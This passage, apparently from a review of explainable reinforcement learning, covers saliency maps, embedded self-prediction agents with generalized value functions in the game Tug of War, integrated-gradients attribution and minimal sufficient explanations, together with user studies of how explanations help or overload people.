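The researchers also found signs of overload in how long people took. The everything group ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. To see whether the two explanations interfered with each other, the researchers added up the extra time people took with each one alone. For example, if a decision takes three minutes with no explanation, four with maps and five with bars, the maps add one minute and the bars add two, so both together should take six. At every decision point, the everything group took longer than the total predicted this way.

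The 2020 article reveals a problem with that comparison. The saliency group saw one row of maps, for the action the agent had chosen, whereas the everything group saw four. The extra time may have gone into looking at more maps. The researchers tried to correct for this by estimating the time for one to four rows, but without eye-tracking they could not tell how many rows people had looked at. The everything group also had more to write, because they had to say which map *and* which bar had been most important. That could account for some of the group's 17 timeouts, which were rare, at about 4% of its decisions.

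All this makes the overload result plausible but not firm. Anderson's study and the music-recommender experiment by Kulesza and colleagues both found that people who received the fullest explanations gave the best account of how the system worked. The expected overload never appeared in Kulesza's experiment, but it scored only what people said about the recommender, while the overload in Anderson's study showed up in predictions and time. Kulesza's participants could also leaf back through the paper sheets during the session and had no eight-minute limit on each song.

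Even so, participants in the music study showed signs of strain. Those with the most accurate explanations expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others. They focused much of their attention on the complicated sheet about the current song, and looked at the overview of the whole system about half as often as people whose song sheet was simple. Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though one of the sheets listed all its inputs.

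Kulesza's group suggested starting people with a concrete example and letting them open the more abstract explanation when they wanted it. Anderson's group also came to favour explanations on demand, because people needed different help at different decisions and sometimes none. Neither experiment tested such an interface. The later real-estate study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, came closer by giving detail in stages, but it did not involve an agent making a series of moves.

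The problem would be far worse in a larger game such as Tug of War, where the same display for a thousand possible purchases would need 6,000 bars and 30,000 maps.

### What a saliency map can establish

If people have limited attention, a designer has to decide whether saliency maps are worth showing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that researchers have read too much into them. In 11 of the 90 papers they examined, they found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of those claims (7%) had any further experimental support.

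They then tested three such interpretations by changing the game itself and checking whether the map changed as the interpretation implied.

The first concerned Breakout, where strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball through it. The tunnel lights up on the saliency map. To test whether this means the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways. If it had, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel became dimmer when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the other side as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness depended heavily on location, which doesn't fit a general habit of aiming at tunnels.

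The second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was bright on the saliency map throughout, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play by very different amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The agent depended on the score in some way that the map did not show.

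In the same game, measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, and moving enemies closer had almost no effect. The researchers had thought that enemies lit up as they approached, which looked like a sign that the agent was monitoring threats.

Atrey and colleagues still recommend using saliency maps to come up with hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by experiment. The study with the hint dots fits this advice because its researchers already knew which agent depended on the dots.

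The objection applies only in part to the maps in the 124-person experiment. One of Atrey's complaints is that blurring or masking pixels creates pictures that could never occur in the game, so the network's response to them may mean little. The experiment's maps instead relied on changes such as turning an enemy fort into a friendly one, which creates a position the game could produce. A bright fort on the friend/enemy map does mean that the prediction would change if the fort switched sides. But inferring a strategy from this, such as "it checks for friends first", is still guesswork, and participants could test their guesses only by waiting to see what the agent did next.

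Researchers have since tried to make saliency more measurable. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of all the pixels in one object, such as the paddle in Pong, and average the total over a fixed set of game positions. The result is one number per object, which they can track through training and compare between agents. They also check the numbers against behaviour, for example by changing the colours in Breakout and seeing how well each agent copes, and report that differences in the numbers go with measurable differences in play. This answers much of Atrey's criticism for researchers comparing training runs, but a user who wants to know why the agent made one move would still need something else.

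### Explanations during live play

In the 2018 experiment, the game stopped at every decision, and the participants never played alongside the agent. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations in a game that kept going. Thirty-eight people played Overcooked-AI, in which a person and an agent prepare orders together in a shared kitchen. One part of the agent picks a subtask from a list of twelve, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carries it out. The subtasks have names that people understand, so the researchers could turn them directly into short messages.

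In a pilot test, showing every subtask overwhelmed people because the agent could change its choice at every time step. The final version gave a message only at certain moments, such as when the person blocked the agent's path, and waited at least six seconds between messages. Fourteen participants read the messages on screen, ten heard them spoken and fourteen received none. Each person played four rounds of 80 seconds.

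The explanations didn't significantly improve scores. People without them averaged 125 points, and people with them averaged 114 (p = .136). Reported workload didn't differ significantly either. Players who heard the messages improved fastest from round to round, by 11.2 points compared with 5.4 for those with no messages, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Fernandes and Sardinha point out that the study was too small to detect a medium-sized effect. But a 95% confidence interval calculated from their figures runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4, so these messages are unlikely to produce a big improvement for players like these. Nearly all the participants were experienced gamers, who may have worked out the agent's habits quickly without help.

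The messages were also very different from reward bars, because they described what the agent was about to do without giving a reason for choosing it over other actions. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until later rounds. The software controlled when each message appeared, so the study didn't test letting players ask for an explanation when they wanted one.

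## An agent whose values are built from predicted outcomes

Reward bars suited the tank game because its designers gave the agent six types of reward. Tug of War has a single reward, for winning, which arrives only when the game ends, so it cannot be split into bars. Lin and colleagues therefore built an *embedded self-prediction* (ESP) model. Their agent predicts things a person can name, such as how much damage Immortals will do to the top base, and computes its Q-values from those predictions alone.

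### Predicting something other than reward

An ordinary Q-value is a prediction of future reward. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) showed that the same mathematics can predict many other quantities. For example, a program can learn to predict how many more moves a game will last by treating each move as a reward of 1. Sutton's group used the idea on a mobile robot, which learned many predictions about its own sensors at the same time.

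Lin and colleagues call such a prediction a *generalized value function* (GVF). The designer picks a feature f, which is any number the program can measure at each step. The GVF of an action is the discounted total of that feature to expect if the agent takes the action and then follows its policy π:

Q_f(s, a) = E[f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …]

Here E means the average over everything that might happen, and f₀, f₁ and f₂ are the values of the feature at successive steps. Suppose the feature is damage to the enemy's top base, and a purchase leads to damage of 10, 0 and 20 over the next three waves. With a discount factor of 0.9, the GVF is 10 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 20 = 26.2. If the attack in the third wave succeeds only half the time, the GVF drops to 18.1. With Tug of War's discount factor of 0.9999, the GVF in the first case would be 29.996, very close to the undiscounted sum of 30, so a person can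 read the agents' damage predictions as plain totals.

Every GVF predicts an outcome under a particular policy. The same ten Marines may do a lot of damage if the agent keeps reinforcing them and very little if it switches lanes. For a given policy, the prediction has a definite right answer, which an experimenter can estimate by taking the action, letting the agent play on many times, and averaging the results.

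### From predictions to a Q-value

The ESP model consists of two neural networks. The first takes a state and an action and outputs one GVF for each feature, a list written Q_F(s, a). The second, called the *combining function* C, turns that list into a single Q-value:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

In the version with 17 features, the first network produces 17 predictions for every purchase the agent could make. The second network uses each set of predictions to estimate the chance of winning, and the agent makes the purchase with the highest estimate. A "self-prediction" is a prediction of what will happen under the agent's own policy.

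The agent learns the combining function C, which doesn't have to be a sum. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the types of reward and C adds them up. A sum would work badly in Tug of War. Suppose one purchase leaves both of the agent's bases at half health, and another leaves one base untouched and the other destroyed. The total damage is the same, but the second purchase loses the game.

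How much the predictions can explain depends on the features and the discount factor. With γ set to zero, each GVF equals the feature's value at the current step, and the model becomes an ordinary network with hand-made inputs. A designer could also use the reward as the only feature and have C pass its predicted value through unchanged. That agent might play well, but its only prediction would be the Q-value that needed explaining.

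The main reason to build the agent this way is soundness. Suppose an engineer trains a separate network to predict damage for a standard agent, which computes Q-values directly from the game state. The network might correctly predict that buying Marines will save the top base, but the agent could have bought them for another reason, because it didn't use that prediction to compute its Q-values.

In the ESP model, the combining function receives only the predictions, not the game state. Two purchases with identical predictions therefore get identical Q-values, so the agent can prefer one purchase to another only if their predictions differ. Even wrong predictions are part of why the agent prefers a purchase.

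This explains only the step from predictions to values. Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022), in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, point out that a GVF's definition specifies what is predicted, but not why the network produced a particular number. If the network is non-linear, its weights are hard to interpret. A user of an ESP agent can learn that it predicts Immortals will destroy the top base, but not which units on the map led to that prediction.

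### Training both networks at once

Lin and colleagues adapted the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard way of doing Q-learning with a neural network. A DQN stores its past experience and trains on random samples of it. It also keeps a frozen copy of the network, called the *target network*, and uses the copy to compute the values that the working network should move towards. The new version, ESP-DQN, has a frozen copy of both networks and works as follows:

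1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value or, some of the time, a random one. In Tug of War the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over 40,000 steps.
2. The program stores the state, the action, the reward, the features it measured and the next state.
3. It draws a random batch of stored steps, 32 at a time in Tug of War. For each one, it uses the frozen networks to find the best action a′ in the next state s′.
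4. It adjusts the GVF network towards F + γQ′_F(s′, a′), the features just measured plus the discounted predictions of the frozen copy.
5. It adjusts the combining function towards r + βQ′(s′, a′), where r is the reward, β is the discount factor for rewards and Q′ is the frozen copies' Q-value.
6. Every 6,000 steps in Tug of War, it replaces the frozen copies with the current networks.

Suppose an attack does 10 damage in this wave, and the frozen network predicts 18 more after the best next purchase. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the GVF network is 10 + 0.9 × 18 = 26.2. This matches the earlier total, because damage of 0 in the next wave and 20 in the one after has a discounted total of 18 at the next wave. If the frozen networks estimate a 0.6 chance of winning after that purchase, the target for the combining function is just under 0.6, because there is no reward until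 the game ends.

The program keeps the two errors separate, so adjusting the combining function in step 5 does not change the GVF network. Otherwise, training would push its outputs towards whatever numbers best helped to estimate the chance of winning, and the output labelled "damage to the top base" could stop predicting that damage.

The training is still circular, because the policy depends on the Q-values, the Q-values depend on the predictions, and the predictions describe what will happen under the policy. Suppose the agent learns its damage predictions while attacking early, then switches to defending early because it wins more often that way. Its predictions are now out of date. Correcting them changes the Q-values, which may change the policy again. Freezing the copies slows this cycle by giving both networks fixed targets for thousands of steps, but it doesn't ensure that the cycle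 ever settles.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Lin and colleagues proved that a simplified version, ESP-Table, converges. It replaces both networks with tables. One table stores the predictions for each state-action pair, and the other stores Q-values. Because predictions can take infinitely many values, a function h first sorts them into a finite number of cells, for example by rounding.

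The theorem states that for any tolerance ε above zero, there is some number of steps K between updates of the frozen tables for which, with probability 1, the agent's policy converges to the best possible policy. The predictions end up within ε of the true GVFs for that policy. It requires three conditions:

- The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and its learning rates must shrink neither too fast nor too slowly (they must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number). Ordinary Q-learning needs the same condition.
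- A small enough change in a set of predictions must leave it in the same cell. Rounding breaks this rule at the border between two cells, so strictly speaking the predictions must not settle on a border.
- The features and cells must be *Bellman sufficient*. If one round of updating puts the predictions for two state-action pairs in the same cell, one round of updating their Q-values must also give equal results.

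The last condition is that the features capture everything that matters. Suppose the only feature in Tug of War were damage to the top base. Two purchases could have the same prediction even if one of them would make the agent lose the bottom base and the game. They would share a cell and therefore a Q-value, however long the agent trained.

In the proof, the predictions converge first because their targets are held fixed. Once they are close enough to their final values, they stop moving between cells, so the table of Q-values can converge too. Each interval between updates then amounts to one slightly inaccurate step of a standard planning method, which reaches the best policy if the inaccuracy is small enough.

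The theorem doesn't apply to the neural networks that Lin and colleagues used, but DQN generally has no such guarantee either. The theorem also doesn't cover the case where K = 1, in which the frozen tables change after every step, although convergence results for ordinary Q-learning cover the comparable case.

The proof also doesn't help an engineer choose K. It limits the harm from an error in each interval to 2β/(1 − β)² times that error, and this multiplier is about 200 million for Tug of War's discount factor. That limit is far too pessimistic for a game of at most 40 decisions.

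### Results in three games

Basing every decision on a short list of predictions could make the agent play worse. Lin and colleagues tested this in Tug of War and two standard tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Lunar Lander, it fires thrusters to land a spacecraft.

The researchers compared ESP-DQN with two ordinary agents. DQN-full had the same two-part structure but learned only from the reward, so the numbers passing between its two parts had no assigned meaning. A plain DQN connected the game state directly to the combining network. The researchers trained each agent ten times from scratch.

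In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, all the agents reached the same level of play after about the same amount of experience. In Tug of War, the ESP agents did as well as the ordinary ones or better. The version with 17 features consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100% and trained more stably than the 131-feature version or the ordinary agents. Perhaps the larger set is harder to learn because most of its features are zero most of the time.

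DQN-full consistently failed to learn when only 17 numbers passed between its two parts. With 131 it learned, though more slowly than ESP-DQN. Lin and colleagues suspect that 17 numbers were too few for a network with no guidance about what to pass. ESP-DQN also passed only 17, but its training specified what each number should be.

The ESP agents also had more information to learn from, because they received damage figures during the game, whereas the ordinary agents learned from one win or loss at the end. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, notes that predicting additional signals can help an agent with its main task by making the training signal denser. The results show that an explainable agent can play well, but part of its advantage may come from the extra data.

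The win rate also needs context. Each agent trained against a single fixed opponent, a reasonably strong program, and the researchers measured progress in batches of ten games. The 17-feature agent later lost games to opponents it had not trained against.

Because people will read the predictions, they need to be accurate as well as useful for winning. Lin and colleagues checked them by simulating many continuations of the game from test positions. The average error was small by the end of training in all three games. In Cart Pole it rose sharply before it fell, because an untrained agent drops the pole almost immediately, which makes its future easy to predict.

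A small average error can hide strange individual predictions. The 131-feature agent sometimes predicted that a negative number of units would survive. The 17-feature agent can't do this because its network restricts every output to between 0 and 1, while most outputs of the larger network have no limits. Lin and colleagues suggest adding a function that turns negative outputs into zero. This would remove the impossible numbers, but a prediction of zero survivors could be just as wrong.

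The test positions also came from the agent's own games, so low error on them is weak evidence that the agent predicts accurately against an unfamiliar opponent. Users might most want to check its predictions when it faces such an opponent.

### Showing when an outcome will happen

A GVF also leaves out timing. A prediction of 26.2 could mean damage of 10 now and 20 two waves later, or 26.2 all at once. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split each GVF into a separate prediction for every future step, up to a limit.

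The method was tested on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and deliver them without running out of fuel. Traffic makes each move fail 10% of the time. With 10 units of fuel, the method predicted a pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it predicted a stop for fuel first and no pickup until about step 18. Users can see from these predictions that the plan changes between 9 and 10 units. A single discounted number for each outcome would show only that the drop-off was worth less with 9 units.

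Ruggeri's group compared the predictions with exact calculations, which are possible in such a small world. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every type of event, and they conclude that the explanations are reliable. But the worst individual errors were much larger. For actions the policy had not chosen, the largest error in the predicted chance that the taxi would move at a given step averaged 0.78 across runs. Contrastive explanations rely on predictions for those actions.

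Unlike Lin's group, they trained the predictors after the taxi had learned its policy. The method therefore works with an existing agent, but its predictions describe what will follow from a choice and did not influence the choice. It also gives users much more to read, since 131 features over 40 waves in Tug of War would mean 5,240 predictions for a single purchase.

### Choosing features by hand

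The designer has to choose what the agent predicts. Lin and colleagues offer a general method based on the two kinds of reward an agent can receive, during a game and at its end. The designer includes some features for how the game ends and others for the variables that describe the state or make up the reward.

If a variable has a few meaningful ranges, such as safe and unsafe angles for the pole in Cart Pole, the feature is 1 whenever the variable is in a given range, and its GVF predicts how long the agent will spend in that range. For a variable such as health, the feature is the change at each step, and the GVF predicts the total future change.

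The smaller Tug of War agent has 17 features. Twelve are for the damage that each of three unit types does to each of four bases, four are for which base has the lowest health at the end, and one is for whether the game reaches wave 40. The larger agent also predicts future income, the number of units each side will produce, and the damage that each type of unit will do to each other type. Its 131 features include 60 for surviving units, one for each combination of three unit types, five stretches of a lane, two lanes and two players.

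The smaller set was enough to win, but it explains less. If a user asks why the agent is saving for a pylon, none of the 17 predictions is about money, so the user would have to work out the purpose from damage several waves later. The 131-feature agent predicts income directly, but gives the user many more numbers to search.

Many deep-learning researchers dislike hand-made features, because a major attraction of neural networks is that they find useful patterns without them. Lin and colleagues reply that the benefits of such features outweigh the drawbacks in applications where people need good explanations. Without meaningful features, they argue, an explanation can only highlight parts of the raw input, as a saliency map does. They add that suitable features often exist already or can be obtained from experts with reasonable effort.

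This is convincing for Tug of War, where the program can read damage and income straight from the game. It is less convincing for an agent that works from camera images, where someone has to label what each picture contains. *LICORICE* (2024) reduces that work by choosing which examples to label. It needed 500 labels or fewer in three test environments and up to 5,000 in two harder ones, with no loss of performance.

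A deeper objection is that designers have to know in advance what matters. A designer who thought AlphaStar's extra workers were a waste, as the commentators did at first, would probably not have included a feature for them. If an ESP agent also built extra workers, its explanation would have to rely on other predictions, such as future income. That explanation would be sound, but it might not help anyone understand the strategy.

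Kearney and colleagues would instead start from the agent's own experience. They argue that an agent can build its knowledge by adding new predictions about its sensations and actions, without human labels or categories. They also describe experiments in which people benefited from seeing or feeling raw predictions. In one, a person controlling a robotic third arm positioned it more precisely when they felt predictions of motor torque, a sign of impact, as vibrations on their own arm. But torque has a simple physical meaning and the person received only one signal, so the experiment doesn't show that people could understand a hundred predictions invented by an agent.

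### Finding features automatically

Researchers have several ways to let an agent discover what to predict. In one method described in *Reinforcement Learning*, a "question network" proposes signals, an "answer network" learns to predict them, and an outer training loop adjusts the questions. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) applies this method to a trading agent. The method is meant to help the agent learn, and a signal that is useful for learning may not mean anything to a person.

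The review *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that in most work people still design the signals by hand, although useful signals are not always easy to define in advance. It also reports that methods for discovering signals don't necessarily produce ones whose weighted sum equals the reward. The ESP model could handle such signals because its combining function can be non-linear, but someone would still have to name them.

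Language models can supply names for features. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces iTRACE, a system in which a model that handles both images and text is given pictures of a game and lists the features a player would need. For a skiing game, these included the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's sideways speed. A second model writes code to measure the features, and a small network learns to imitate that code, because running the code itself during training would be about 20,000 times slower.

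In three test environments, a decision tree using these features performed similarly to a network that worked directly from images. The study used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer language models would probably do at least as well. The researchers did not test whether people understood the resulting agents better. The features also describe the present, whereas an ESP agent needs features whose future totals are informative.

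*TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model rewrites the reward function's code to return the reward as separate, named parts. This would automate making the reward bars for the tank game, but it would not help in Tug of War, where the reward has no parts.

Some newer methods still require a list of features at the start. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) fits a simple formula to the value of each state, with a weight for every feature or pair of features, and uses it to guide training. In a small taxi game, this method made training steadier than with a standard DQN and identified having the passenger on board as an important subgoal. The weights show how much each feature matters, but only for features on the list.

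*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) presents a method for choosing from a long list of yes-or-no statements about the current state. The method keeps the statements that separate states with different consequences. In the paper's example, an agent moves around a loop of four positions and earns a reward in positions 1 and 3. An agent that knows only whether its position is even earns 9.5 on average. The average falls to 9.1 if the agent knows only whether its position is divisible by three, because it can't tell position 1 from positions 2 and 4.

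This is similar to Bellman sufficiency, but it measures how much an incomplete set of features could reduce performance. If states that look the same to the agent differ in Q-value by at most ε, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best policy. Raman and colleagues report that their method recovered sets that people had chosen by hand and performed as well or better. A person or a language model still has to list the candidate features, and an ESP version would have to select predictions about the future.

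A feature that helps the agent choose well may be a poor one to show a person. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports user studies of features that software had found in the training of language-model agents. Some looked helpful but were counterproductive when people used them.

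## Explaining one choice with 131 features

An embedded self-prediction agent has a list of predictions for every purchase it could make, and its combining function turns each list into an estimated chance of winning, called a Q-value. To explain why the agent prefers one purchase to another, Lin and colleagues split the gap between the two Q-values into shares, one for each feature. The lists alone don't show how much each difference between them contributed to that gap, for example when one purchase is predicted to lead to more damage to the enemy but less income.

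### Splitting the gap between two actions

The combining function is a neural network, so the effect of one prediction depends on the others. For example, extra damage to the enemy may be worth very little when the agent's own base is about to be destroyed. This makes the split harder than it would be with a weighted sum. If each point of damage always added 0.01 to the estimated chance of winning, a purchase predicted to do 10 more points of damage would get a share of 0.1 for damage.

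To deal with this, the researchers adapted a method called *integrated gradients*. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it to show which inputs, such as the pixels of a picture, are responsible for a network's output. A gradient is a slope that measures how fast the output changes as one input changes. The slope at a single point can miss an input's effect. For example, an output might rise from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stay flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so a method that uses only that slope would attribute none of the output to the input, even though moving the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. An estimated chance of winning is likely to flatten in the same way once a win is nearly certain.

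Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a straight path to the input from a starting point called the *baseline*. For pictures, Sundararajan's group used a completely black image as the baseline. Lin and colleagues use the predictions for the action the agent rejected. If x is the list of predictions for the preferred action and x′ is the list for the rejected one, the weight of feature i is:

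θᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the rejected action to 1 at the preferred one. The feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two predictions, θᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

In a simple example, the combining function has two features, C = x₁x₂. The rejected action has predictions (1, 1) and the preferred one has (3, 2), so their values are 1 and 6, and the gap to explain is 5. The slope for x₁ equals x₂, which rises from 1 to 2 along the path and averages 1.5. The slope for x₂ equals x₁, which rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2.

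| Feature | Rejected action | Preferred action | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | | | **5** |

The contributions add up to the gap, a property called *completeness*. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that it holds for almost any network in common use. A program can only sample the path, so the sum is approximate. The Tug of War agents' explanations use 30 steps. With that many steps, a program that measured the slope at the start of each one would get 4.93 in this example instead of 5.

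The resulting chart looks much like the reward bars in the tank game, but the tank agent chose its targets by adding up the numbers in its bars. In Tug of War, a separate calculation produces the contributions after the agent has chosen a purchase, using the same predictions and combining function the agent used.

### How much of the split is a convention

Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the gap between the Q-values. That is a weak test, because many other splits would pass it, such as giving x₁ all 5 points and x₂ none.

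Reasonable methods can divide the credit differently. Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 while x₂ stays at 1 adds 2, and raising x₂ afterwards adds 3. In the opposite order, raising x₂ adds 1 and raising x₁ adds 4. Both orders are paths between the same two points, and both give a total of 5. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with identical roles and values.

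Another fair method, which comes from research on sharing costs, averages each input's credit over every possible order of changing the inputs. In the multiplication example it also gives 3 and 2. The two methods disagree on a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. If the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because that input is smaller at every point along the line, while averaging over the orders gives each input half. Sundararajan's group admit that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

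Tug of War has this kind of structure because a player loses as soon as either base falls, so the weaker base matters most. If a purchase protects both bases, the attribution method could determine how much of the credit the stronger one gets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they make. Users of a game interface are unlikely to read a list of assumptions, but the interface can warn them not to rely much on the order of two bars of similar length. In the multiplication example, x₁ ranked ahead on the straight line and behind on one of the other paths.

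### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

Contributions put all the features on one scale, but there are still 131 of them. To shorten the list, Lin and colleagues use a *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), the smallest set of favourable features whose total contribution outweighs that of all the unfavourable ones. A program finds it by adding up the unfavourable contributions, then taking the favourable ones, largest first, until their sum is greater.

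Suppose the contributions are +0.20, +0.12, +0.05, −0.18 and −0.06. The unfavourable ones total 0.24. The largest favourable one is smaller than that, but the largest two add up to 0.32, so they form the MSX. The first and third would also be enough, with a total of 0.25, but when several sets of the same size are sufficient, the procedure picks the one with the largest total.

A user who sees only those two features misses a drawback of 0.18, which is almost as large as the biggest advantage. The preference also looks stronger than it is, because the two features add up to 0.32 but the agent's margin over all five is 0.13.

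An earlier version, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, addressed this by pairing the favourable set with a set of critical drawbacks, which shows why every reason in the MSX is necessary. To find the second set, we leave out the smallest reason in the MSX, which reduces the total here from 0.32 to 0.20. We then look for the fewest drawbacks that add up to more than 0.20. The drawback of 0.18 isn't enough alone, so the set contains both drawbacks. Lin's group dropped this second set, although their charts show all the contributions and highlight the ones in the MSX.

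The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) used it for planning programs, including one that recommended courses to university students. The explanation had to prove that the recommendation beat every alternative, even if everything left out had its worst possible value. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, by Erwig, Fern and colleagues, compared just two actions instead. This usually takes fewer reasons, because an action may beat each alternative for a different reason.

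These earlier systems produced short explanations. Erwig's group tested theirs on a game in which an agent collects fruit and avoids lightning, with nine types of reward. In the vast majority of comparisons, one reason was enough. When the agent preferred right to left, for example, a single fruit was worth 0.14, which outweighed the combined drawbacks of about 0.12. Khan and colleagues also tried their method on a program that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. An explanation could have had up to 19 terms, but none of the 382 situations they tested needed more than six. In the course adviser, explanations needed more terms when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best, so the length of an MSX can be a rough sign of a close decision.

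Neither system had anything like 131 features, and Lin and colleagues don't report how long the sets usually are in Tug of War.

### Explaining purchases in Tug of War

The 17-feature agent provides a simple case. Enemy Immortals are threatening its top base, and it has too few Marine buildings in that lane to stop them. It buys four Marine buildings and one Baneling building there. Lin and colleagues compare this with the largest possible purchase for the bottom lane, ten Marine buildings and one Baneling building. The largest contribution comes from the damage Immortals will do to the top base, which the agent predicts will be about 80% of the base's health if it buys for the bottom lane and almost none if it defends the top. Anyone who knows the rules can follow this explanation, because Marines beat Immortals.

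In another game, the same agent faced an opponent it had not trained against. A large force was attacking its bottom base, and the agent had 1,500 minerals, the game's currency, enough for a proper defence. It bought only one Baneling building for that lane and lost the base and the game. The researchers compared this purchase with one they considered better, two Marine and four Baneling buildings in the same lane.

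The contributions show that the agent did expect the larger purchase to protect the bottom base. The damage its own Banelings would do in the top lane outweighed that advantage. In effect, the agent was saving up for a top-lane attack and overestimated what it would achieve. After further analysis, the researchers concluded that the agent had probably never lost to such a bottom-lane attack in training, where it always played the same opponent. They suggest training against more varied opponents.

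The MSX alone would be a poor guide to this mistake because it contains only reasons for the agent's choice. It would show the expected damage in the top lane but not the danger in the bottom lane. To recognise the mistake, a user has to see both and know the game well enough to judge that the agent has weighed them badly.

The agent lost another game in the same way, with the lanes reversed. Its top base was down to about 35% of its health, and it bought two Baneling buildings for the bottom lane when the researchers would have bought an Immortal building for the top. Again, the expected damage to an enemy base outweighed the expected damage to its own. In both games the researchers knew the result and compared the agent's purchase with one they already thought was better. A user who doesn't know that the agent is about to lose would have less reason to examine the purchase, and might compare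 it with the wrong alternative.

The example from the 131-feature agent shows how much harder the full list is to read. The two sides are evenly matched in the top lane, but the agent has too few units in the bottom lane, where it faces Immortals. It prefers eight Marine buildings there to five Baneling buildings. The bars did not fit in one chart, so the researchers split them into 11 groups, such as damage by units attacking the bases and the number of friendly units surviving in the bottom lane.

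The most important contribution is again the damage that enemy Immortals will do to a base, this time the bottom one. The agent predicts more future income if it buys Banelings, because it predicts a longer game and each wave brings another payment. A user who saw only the predictions could easily take this as a point in favour of Banelings. The agent also predicts many more Marines after buying Marine buildings, but the contribution from their number is close to zero, and the damage they will do contributes more.

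Lin and colleagues were puzzled that Marines that survive in the middle of the lane count against the purchase, while Marines that survive close to the enemy base count in favour of it. They suggest that the middle may be too far from the enemy base to be useful. To investigate a negative bar like this one, a user would need the predictions as well as the contribution, because the bar looks the same whether the agent expects less of something good or more of something bad.

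### From thousands of bars to a set of controls

All of this explains a single comparison. If a user narrows the thousands of possible purchases down to 20, there are still 20 × 131 = 2,620 predictions to look at. Comparing the best purchase with each of the other 19 produces 19 × 131 = 2,489 contributions, and comparing every possible pair produces 24,890. The next wave brings a new decision with its own set of numbers.

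Lin and colleagues end their account of the 131-feature agent by calling the MSX critical for understanding a preference quickly and recommending interfaces that let users explore contributions and predictions step by step and on demand. They did not design such an interface, but their examples suggest what its controls would need to do.

Users would need to group features. Because contributions add up, a program can replace 131 bars with 11 group totals, which cuts the 2,489 contributions to 209. It can't do the same with the predictions, since adding income to damage makes no sense. Totals can also hide conflicts within a group. Contributions of +0.20 and −0.18 add up to only +0.02, so it would be safer to show the favourable and unfavourable totals separately. The right grouping also depends on the user's question. Someone worried about the bottom lane would want to group features by lane,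 while someone checking whether the agent understands Immortals would group them by unit type.

Users would also need to filter out features with small contributions, but this can mislead them if many of those contributions have the same sign. A hundred contributions of 0.002 add up to 0.2, as much as the largest single contribution in the earlier example. An interface that hides small contributions should therefore show their total.

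Some evidence from chess suggests that irrelevant information does harm. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) gave 40 fairly strong players 15 puzzles, with or without a saliency map that marked the pieces behind a chess program's move. The researchers' own method tries to mark only pieces that affect that particular move.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
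|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| The researchers' focused map | 72% | 67 seconds |
| Map by the method of Greydanus and colleagues | 41% | 71 seconds |
| Map by a method of Iyer and colleagues | 25% | 102 seconds |

Players often found the Greydanus maps confusing because the maps marked several pieces that had nothing to do with the tactic. But the maps with the worst result marked few pieces, so a short explanation doesn't help if it leaves out the right things. That result is a little doubtful, because the paper's text describes those maps as marginally better than none, which contradicts its figures. A good map also hints at the solution, so the experiment measured help with chess more than understanding of the program.

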